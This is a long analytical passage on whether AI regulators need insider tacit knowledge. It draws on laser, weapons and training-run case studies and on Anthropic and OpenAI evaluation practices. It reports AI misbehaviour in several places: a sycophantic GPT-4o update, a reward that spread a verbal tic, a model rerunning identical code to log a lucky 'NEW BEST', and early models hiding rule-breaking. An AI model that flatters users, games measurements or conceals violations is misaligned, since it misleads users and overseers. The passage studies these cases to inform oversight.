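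These histories are weaker evidence than they first appear. MacKenzie concedes that the Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with an earlier programme, and that the first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have worked. He also concedes that the timings prove little, because each country had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Some of what the early physicists lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from other branches of engineering. Latecomers also knew that a weapon could be built, which was a great advantage and required no contact with an earlier programme.

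So skilled people with documents, money and time did succeed, but they needed nearly as many resources as starting again would have taken. This is enough to support the modest claim in Ritchie (2023), *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, that the loss of tacit knowledge is one of several things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

The designers interviewed insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement, but they also had reason to oppose a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that only testing could form that judgement. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, tests were the main product of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. MacKenzie replies that staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists,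 who might have been expected to. Ray Kidder, the one public dissenter at Livermore, also valued the designers' judgement. He told Congress that the country could keep its arsenal reliable without tests by relying partly on experienced designers. Staff at AI developers who tell a regulator that only insiders can understand a model deserve the same scrutiny, since they too may benefit from being believed.

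Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reviewed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. She compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that written protocols are incomplete, partly because laboratories adapt them and rarely record the changes. Even the American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between their own sites. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough.

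In his review, Jacques Hymans praises the book but points out that it never defines success. He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved as much as it did if, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues, it was organised in the opposite way to what efficient use of knowledge requires. His question shows why these cases are difficult to use as evidence about tacit knowledge. The programmes that failed also suffered from secrecy, fear and bad management, and Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Any of these problems could ruin a project even if its staff had perfect instructions.

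### How far the evidence reaches

These few studies show that written instructions sometimes fail, even when readers are capable and motivated. They do not show how often, because they are not a random sample of attempts to copy technical work.

They also describe each skill at an early stage. Collins describes how a difficult procedure becomes routine. People talk to each other and notice what they had left out, scientists explain what had been mysterious, the skill spreads through most of the field, and eventually someone builds it into a device that others can switch on. Two Canadian firms were already making TEA lasers when he wrote his first study, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. Buying equipment does not always replace skill, though. Iraq bought a great deal of advanced equipment for its nuclear programme and, by MacKenzie's account, was still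 held back by a lack of skilled staff, among other obstacles.

The skill of testing an AI model may be easier to pass on than most laboratory skills, because much of the apparatus is software. A developer can give a regulator the program that tests a model on a set of tasks, along with the prompts and settings that produced the best score. The regulator then doesn't have to reconstruct the method from a description, as readers of the early laser papers did. New models may still need new methods, so some of the skill will always be at an early stage of development.

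### Building a thing and judging it

These studies all concern people who wanted to make something work. A regulator wants to know whether a claim about a model is true and whether its risks are acceptable, which can take much less skill than making the model work. Collins, a sociologist, could easily tell which laboratories had a working laser. One laboratory showed him apparatus it had kept from a visiting physicist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. An official who promises confidentiality may likewise be shown things that a rival company would not.

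Contact can also teach things that help a builder but not a judge. Collins points out that a visitor may pick up a good habit from the host without either realising that it matters. The visitor's experiment then works, which is all the visitor wanted. An official who picks up an engineer's habits this way but never trains a model has learned nothing that helps with a decision.

The sapphire case gives less reason to think that judging is easy. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group decided that the Russian results were genuine, almost a year before they could reproduce them. The care the Russians took impressed them. When Chekhov worked in Glasgow, he also correctly told them which changes would make a reading worse. They then stayed confident through months of failure and despite his mistake about the crystal. They were right, but they were experienced experimenters who could recognise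 careful work. A visitor without that background might have been equally impressed by someone who was merely confident.

There was also a reason to believe the Russians without visiting them. Nearly everything that can go wrong in this measurement makes $Q$ look too low, so it is hard to get a high value by accident. Tests of what an AI model can do are often lopsided in a similar way. If the model has not seen the answers or found a way to cheat, a success shows that it can do the task, while a failure may only show that the testers were not good at elicitation. An official can learn both principles by reading about them. Judging whether a particular failure is due to the model or the testers is harder, and may well take practice.

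Judging a technology is most like building it when nobody can test it directly. Weapons designers, for example, have to decide whether two weapons made to the same design are similar enough to treat as identical. They rely on their experience of designing and testing, and senior colleagues review junior designers' proposals. Some questions about AI models are similar. An official has to infer whether a model would behave well during a real crisis, with powers nobody would give it in a test, and people who have seen many models misbehave may infer this better. By contrast, an official can find out whether a model can finish a coding task by watching it, as Collins could with a laser.

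Intelligence analysts are perhaps the nearest parallel to regulators in this literature, since they judge weapons programmes without building weapons. Kathleen Vogel, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence, Volume 57, Number 3* (2013), argues that analysts of biological weapons paid too much attention to published knowledge, materials and equipment, and too little to hands-on skill and local working conditions. As a result, they described a rapidly growing threat. The government responded mainly by bringing in more technical experts, but Vogel wants teams that combine technical and social analysis, and ask who has the relevant experience and what it takes to make equipment work in a particular place.

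On this view, an analyst needs to know where a skill matters and who has it, but does not need to have the skill. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even a "sketchy picture" of a programme's knowledge and organisation would improve on past assessments. A regulator could get much of the same kind of information about an AI developer in writing, by asking who ran each important test, what experience they had, how long they worked on it and whether they have since left.

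Embedded evaluators learn from a developer's staff and then report to people who have never worked there. They usually have to pass on a finding, such as that a test was too easy or that staff ignored a warning, and the reader can act on it without an engineer's skill. The go-betweens in the laser study were trying to pass on the ability to build a laser, so their failure doesn't necessarily count against embedded evaluators. The reader does have to decide how much to trust the evaluator, as the Glasgow group did with Chekhov, but usually without spending a week with them in the laboratory.

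## What is learned from training runs and failed experiments

Nobody can work out from theory how best to train a large language model, so developers learn much of it by trying. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that also builds open models, describes how it trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The playbook calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Frontier developers rarely publish such candid accounts of their own runs, so open projects are the best guide to what their staff are probably learning.

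Choosing training data is a good example. Training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material, apparently because they are so specialised and their style is so narrow. Earlier research had recommended making a quarter of the training data code, because code also improves reasoning in ordinary language. The Hugging Face team tested this with ablations, which are short training runs that change one thing at a time. The model did significantly worse on English tests, so they cut the share to 10%. That result is easy to write down and copy, but it is harder to learn from the team's playbook which of the many possible ablations are worth running for a different model.

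### Reading an unstable run

During a long run, staff watch for spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. Some pass harmlessly, while others mean that the run is failing. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, saw many spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the people who saw the plot and sent in opinions, some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and some thought it looked acceptable. They were all reading the same curve, so the skill can't be very reliable.

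The team decided to tolerate a spike if the loss soon returned to its earlier path. They also capped the size of each update to the model and skipped updates that looked abnormal, which made the spikes less severe but did not stop them. At around 80,000 steps, they encountered a small spike they called "The Bad Spike", after which the loss never returned to its old level. They rebuilt the internal records of the optimiser, the program that decides how to adjust the parameters, and then tried a different optimiser. Each change seemed to work at first, but the problem returned.

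The team finally solved the problem with QK-Norm, a published technique that keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The team had known about QK-Norm from the start. In a more informal write-up, Marin admits it thought QK-Norm "wasn't a necessary idea, not for us", because other trial runs had gone smoothly without it. Like Ryle's chess player, the team knew the maxim but didn't see that it applied. In this case, though, their own experience had misled them into dismissing correct written advice.

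Later developers may have less need to interpret loss spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers three models, the largest trained on 17 trillion tokens, and all three finished training without a loss spike. Collins described a similar change with lasers, where a difficult skill eventually became part of the equipment.

### A fault the loss curve did not show

Hugging Face's team ran into a fault that nobody could have found by watching the loss. They had tested their plans for SmolLM3 in ablations of 100 billion tokens, then launched the full run of 11 trillion tokens, which would take nearly a month on 384 GPUs.

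Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The fall coincided with slow disk reads. The full dataset had overfilled a shared storage system, which had begun moving parts of it elsewhere mid-run. The team copied the data to each machine's own disks, but sudden drops in speed continued. They could reproduce these drops on any single machine they tried, which ruled out broken hardware. The remaining difference from the ablations was the planned length of the run, and shortening it made the drops smaller. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The team replaced that program with the one they had used for an earlier model.

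The loss then looked noisier, which reminded the team of a bug from a few years before, when they had not shuffled their data thoroughly enough. They checked and found that the replacement program read each document in order, so one long, poor-quality file could fill a whole batch. This step relied on experience more than any other in the account. A newcomer might have found the same cause but would probably have taken longer.

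The SmolLM3 team reshuffled the data and relaunched the run, and for two days nothing looked wrong. At about 1 trillion tokens, they compared SmolLM3's checkpoints with those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had trained with a similar recipe. SmolLM3 was larger but was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point. Its loss was still falling, but its test scores were rising too slowly.

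The SmolLM3 team had tested every change to the model's design and data since SmolLM2. The most obvious untested change was splitting the model across two GPUs, which they did because it was too big for one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version performed worse. Both parts were starting from the same random seed, so their initial values were correlated when they should have been independent. The team found the bug and fixed it with two lines of code within a day of noticing the gap. They discarded the first trillion tokens of training and started again.

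Their ablations had used the same split without raising suspicion, presumably because every run in each comparison had the same fault. A record, the saved scores of an earlier model, exposed the fault. An official with both sets of scores could have seen that something was wrong. Finding the cause took people who knew exactly what they had and had not tested, although a careful list would have contained most of that information.

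Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, but did much better when the questions came in a different format. The team discovered that test questions had leaked into the training data in that other format, and training on them seems to have made the model worse at the standard one. Someone who knew only that leaks usually raise scores would have ruled out this explanation.

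Ablations are also the main way to predict how a large run will turn out, and part of this skill has become a published formula. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the notes to one of the Delphi models, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance. From the smaller Delphi models, the team predicted the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing than the run itself. Abilities are harder to forecast, because small models score near chance on many tests even while the probability they give to the right answer steadily improves. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities first and then converts them into test scores, based on how the two are related in other models. An official who wants early warning of a dangerous ability also has to rely on that conversion, and so has to assume that the same relationship will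 hold for the new model.

### A reward that taught the wrong habit

Reinforcement learning can go wrong without any run looking unstable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but did not consider this especially alarming.

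Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The team then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data. By the time the team found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and staff who tested it noticed the goblin mentions immediately.

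OpenAI had no test for mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers until someone noticed them. The observation was easy to put into words, and any user could have counted the mentions. Tracing them to a particular reward required the training outputs and their scores, which only OpenAI had. An outsider would have needed access to those files, but not necessarily a long time working with OpenAI's staff.

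### What public training records prove

The open projects show that people can write down a great deal of training knowledge when they choose to, and it need not take long. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a public index of experiments with conclusions as short as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." (Z-loss is a small penalty that helps to keep training stable.)

A list of failed experiments is not hard to write, but developers are less likely to publish it than anything else they learn from training. Hugging Face complains that research reports show only what worked, and companies have a further reason to withhold their failures, because rivals could learn from them what not to try. An official might learn more from the failures than from the successes. Suppose a developer tries five ways of stopping a model from deceiving users, and only the fifth works. A system card that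 describes only the fifth would suggest that the developer has solved the problem, while the four failures would suggest that the problem is hard to solve and that the solution might not survive the next round of training.

The records are limited as evidence because they come from organisations that had few commercial secrets to protect and trained models smaller than those at the frontier. The fullest accounts were also written afterwards, by people who already knew which clues had mattered. Anything they could not put into words would be missing, so the accounts can't show how much such knowledge there was.

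Readers may also need experience to use published advice. Hugging Face's advice to test checkpoints early is easy to follow. Its advice to take shortcuts under time pressure, though not too many, is sound but of little use to readers who can't judge how many is too many.

### Copying published results

Attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers give broader evidence because they cover many papers and include failures. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on 255 papers whose methods Raff tried to implement between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the original code. Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

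Raff emailed authors about 50 of the papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. This is weak evidence that personal contact itself made the difference, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may simply have been encouraging. Since the contact was by email, whatever the authors supplied could be put in writing once someone asked. Similarly, Raff recalls that attempts failed largely because of missing steps, unclear notation and unstated settings. In the terms used earlier, this knowledge was mostly unrecorded.

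Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, despite having access to one. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to understand frontier training from papers. The cause might have been poor cluster software at the time or details missing from the papers, and Raff could not tell which. Raff also made all the attempts alone and chose papers partly out of personal interest.

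In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked them to reproduce one central result from each.

| What the papers' authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Code evidently helps, although the groups may differ in other ways, since the authors chose what to release. Missing information is a less likely explanation for the low rate in the top row. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget, and the most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts for comparison. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best current models would probably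 do better. They note that recent models have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is known to work.

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Collins's categories of tacit knowledge to reproducing a paper's results. Their system first reads the code of papers that the target paper cites, which they treat as recovering relational knowledge. It then runs its own attempt and learns from the errors (somatic knowledge), and finally looks for habits shared by many similar papers (collective knowledge). On 40 papers, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average.

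Their definition of tacit knowledge makes this result less surprising than it sounds. If $\phi$ is a decision that someone must make to reproduce a paper, $R_0$ is the paper alone, and $R_3$ adds related papers, their code and the results of running everything, then the tacit knowledge is

$$K = \{\phi : R_0 \nvdash \phi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash \phi\}$$

where $R \vdash \phi$ means that the agent can settle $\phi$ correctly using $R$. On this definition, nothing counts as tacit unless a program can recover it. Li and colleagues have therefore not shown that software can acquire everything Collins meant. They have shown that much of what one paper leaves out is available in other people's code. A regulator could apply the same idea to a developer's reports, but would need the internal code and logs to search.

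### Research taste as a test case

People who think outsiders can't learn the craft of AI research from documents often have research taste in mind, the sense of which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It seems plausible that this sense comes only from years in a good laboratory. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it by having AI models and human experts direct experiments on the same eight problems, including choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

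The person or model under test describes an experiment in words instead of writing code, and a separate AI agent, the same in every case, carries it out and reports the results. They then choose the next experiment, continuing until they have used 40 hours on a single GPU. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading about the field first. They barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

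The score compares how much computing time each side needs. If $C(s)$ is the time taken to reach a result of quality $s$, then the model's multiplier is

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the final result of whichever side did worse. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and results varied enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

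The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. The Glasgow physicists learned a similar patience from Chekhov, but in this case the lesson is short enough to put in an instruction.

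This is fairly good evidence that a long human apprenticeship is not the only way to acquire this part of taste. Opus 5.5 had no such apprenticeship, yet it chose experiments more efficiently than people who had spent years in a laboratory. The model may still have needed private knowledge, since Anthropic trained it, possibly on tasks designed by Anthropic's researchers, and some of their experience may have reached it that way.

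The problems also gave little scope to use what people learn on large runs. Each fitted on one GPU and gave quick, clean scores, whereas the SmolLM3 team had to notice a slight shortfall after days of training on hundreds of GPUs. When Jaffe and Sherburn concealed the scoring method for four of the problems, the multipliers of two other models fell by roughly half, although the fall was not statistically significant with so few problems. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this result reflects the problems more than a human advantage.

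Anthropic built a separate test, called TASTE, for the choice of what to work on, which TasteVal does not cover. Even experienced people often disagree about this choice. TASTE uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its preferred answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic deliberately looked for cases where people agreed, so people probably disagree more about ordinary proposals. Some of what people call taste may therefore concern questions that researchers have not settled.

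### Which lessons bear on risk

Much of this knowledge matters mainly to someone who is paying for a training run. The best share of code, the overfilled storage system and the cure for loss spikes affect a model's cost and quality, but knowing about them would be unlikely to change an official's decision about releasing it. The seed fault is similar, since it made the model weaker and the team had every reason to fix it.

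Marin's leaked test questions were found through the same kind of investigation, but they do bear on risk. If a similar leak lowered a model's score on a test for help with weapons, the developer might release the model with too few safeguards. An official can guard against this by requiring a search of the training data for the test questions and a second test in another format. Forecasts of a larger model's abilities also bear on risk, because they give a government time to prepare. Developers can share these forecasts as numbers.

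Knowledge of how a company rewards its models, and of its failed attempts to correct their behaviour, matters most to regulators. Buck, writing from outside the companies in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, similarly rates insiders' knowledge of alignment training as most important and algorithmic secrets as least. Most of the examples here are things that staff could state or that are in files. Research taste affects risk less directly, through how fast AI improves. The exception is experts' habit of measuring noise before believing a result, which officials need to judge almost any safety claim.

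The safety researcher who noticed the first few goblins is the hardest to classify. The observation was trivial in itself, and nobody could have said then whether it meant anything. Someone who uses the model every day and begins to find it slightly odd could be the first to notice a dangerous habit in the same way.

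## What staff learn by using a model, and how far to trust their impressions

Developers already base some safety decisions on how a model seems to the people who use it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If it could, the company's policy required a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The concern is that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress until developers can no longer assess the risks in time.

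Anthropic had built automated tests for this decision, but most were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to rule anything out. One test was to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 190 times faster with the usual one. Because most of the tests were saturated, the company relied chiefly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

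### The survey of sixteen staff

Sixteen people answered the survey's question about whether better scaffolding and tools had more than a 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

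Staff also said that the model sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some guidance, but that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

Choosing whom to survey is hard. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its heaviest users about Opus 4.5. Three months later, for Opus 4.6, it deliberately included more ordinary users, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It conceded that people who have used a model less are less able to judge it.

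Anthropic's February 2026 risk report then used the survey as its main evidence that a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero.

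METR also objected to the survey's wording. The title named the threshold, staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input for ruling it in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic had followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure.

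METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. Even if Anthropic had picked 15 people at random and all had said "unlikely", up to about 18% of its staff could still have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level.

Anthropic also wrongly counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR learned of the missing answer through correspondence, so it did not need to be on site to find it.

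METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on the staff's impression, which was probably right.

The survey may also have measured the wrong thing. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone completely, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Even if staff were right that a model would make a poor junior colleague, Anthropic would have learned little about that risk from their answers.

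### A fourfold gain that nobody defined

Anthropic gave its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so there was no record of public use to help judge it. This time Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions.

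Anthropic relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model heavily and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The official in charge of its safety policy reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic described the judgement as informed but wrote that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible". Here a developer is stating premise 2 of the argument for going inside, that staff know something they can't put into words.

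Anthropic shared some of this knowledge by publishing examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such result as "NEW BEST". Readers can learn a good deal from this about what the model would be like to work with. They will find it harder to judge how typical the episode was, because Anthropic chose examples that were easy to share, though it believed they were representative.

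Technical staff also estimated how much more productive they were with the model than they would be without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. It might mean that the model was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or it might mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, and some of those tasks may have been worth doing only because AI made them quick.

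Redwood uses a simple model to show how much depends on the definition. If staff effectively work $L$ times faster, AI progress speeds up by a factor of

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

It assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments. With $L = 4$, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dangerous threshold. Redwood guesses that $L$ is about 1.55, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. These figures are rough, since Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the result for $L = 4$ between about 1.3 and 2.1.

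Anthropic estimated that staff would need to report a gain roughly ten times larger before progress doubled, while Redwood's model requires $L$ to be only about 5.3. The two could be consistent if the survey mostly captured "vibes", as Redwood suspects, but Anthropic should then have explained this. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the question, how long people spent on it, and what its leaders believe, even if they can't fully explain why. It would also rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions than from a representative sample. METR wanted a larger sample, which would make the average less noisy but wouldn't help if each respondent had a different question in mind.

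In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. This is good evidence that staff can correct their impressions by checking. But Anthropic checked only claims of success, and acknowledged that this could bias the result. It had likewise questioned only the more alarming answers about Opus 4.6, so neither check could have revealed that staff were underestimating a model.

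In June, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and METR's testing was consistent with this. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in its next risk report, but with noticeably less conviction.

### Testers who were right and lost the argument

Staff impressions can also be better than the measurements. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

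OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Before a launch, experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to the new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company trusted the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered it the company's biggest miss.

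The measurements and the fault may have had the same cause. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, so testing whether they liked the model was a poor way to check whether it had become too agreeable.

The case is weaker evidence for trusting testers than it looks. They noticed that something had changed, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often testers felt that an update was off when it turned out to be harmless. If they say this about most updates, being right about this one is little evidence that their impressions are reliable.

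The testers' impression was also easy to pass on. They told the people deciding on the launch that the model felt "slightly off", and those people gave the comment too little weight. An official with the right to see testers' comments before launch could have read it too. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy. The testers' unease pointed to a gap in the existing tests, and once OpenAI had identified the gap, it could write a test that doesn't require a special feel for the model.

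### When an impression is knowledge

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, while Klein studied firefighters and others who seemed to rely on it successfully. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition if the environment is regular enough to learn from and they have a long time to learn it, with prompt and clear feedback on their judgements. Someone's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

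In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, but at first could not explain how. Researchers then asked them about particular cases and drew out a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. So the nurses' intuition was real knowledge, and a good interviewer could write down much of it.

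A model can be fairly regular, which helps staff learn its behaviour. One fixed version repeats the same sorts of mistakes, and someone who uses it for weeks sees thousands of them. But developers replace versions quickly, and a new scaffold can change what a model can do, as it did in the test where Opus 4.6 sped up code. Some behaviour is also too rare for anyone to learn from experience. Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. An employee with 100 interactions a day would wait at least 1,000 days, on average, to see one case.

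The feedback staff get varies even more. A programmer who relies on a model's code finds out within minutes whether it runs, and perhaps within weeks whether it is any good. The 16 staff who forecast what Opus 4.6 could do with three months of scaffolding work got no such feedback. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months later, after which there was little reason to spend a third month testing the forecasts.

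| What staff judge | Regular enough to learn? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| What mistakes the model makes in their daily work | Yes, for a given version | Yes |
| Whether a new version behaves differently | Mostly | Only if someone runs a blind comparison |
| How much time the model saves them | Less so, as tools and tasks change | Rarely |
| Whether it could replace a colleague after more work on tools | No | Almost never |
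| Whether it would secretly break rules | Too rare to learn by use | Only if someone detects it |

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he did not wash his hands and was infecting them. A sycophantic model can similarly mislead anyone who judges it by using it. It praises their ideas and agrees with their conclusions, so the conversations go well, and they may trust the model more because of the sycophancy they are supposed to detect.

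### Felt speed and measured speed

People who use AI at work rarely learn how much time it saves them, because they don't do the same task both with and without it. METR (2025) compared impressions with measurements in a randomised trial of 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools.

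The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They were skilled and knew the code well, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR suspected that the slowdown might not hold more widely, but considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson.

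The slowdown does not seem to have lasted. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not work without it, even for a trial. Their refusal makes their impressions harder to check, but doesn't show that those impressions were wrong.

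Another check is to examine the work itself. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the time staff actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and thinks the true gain was substantially lower.

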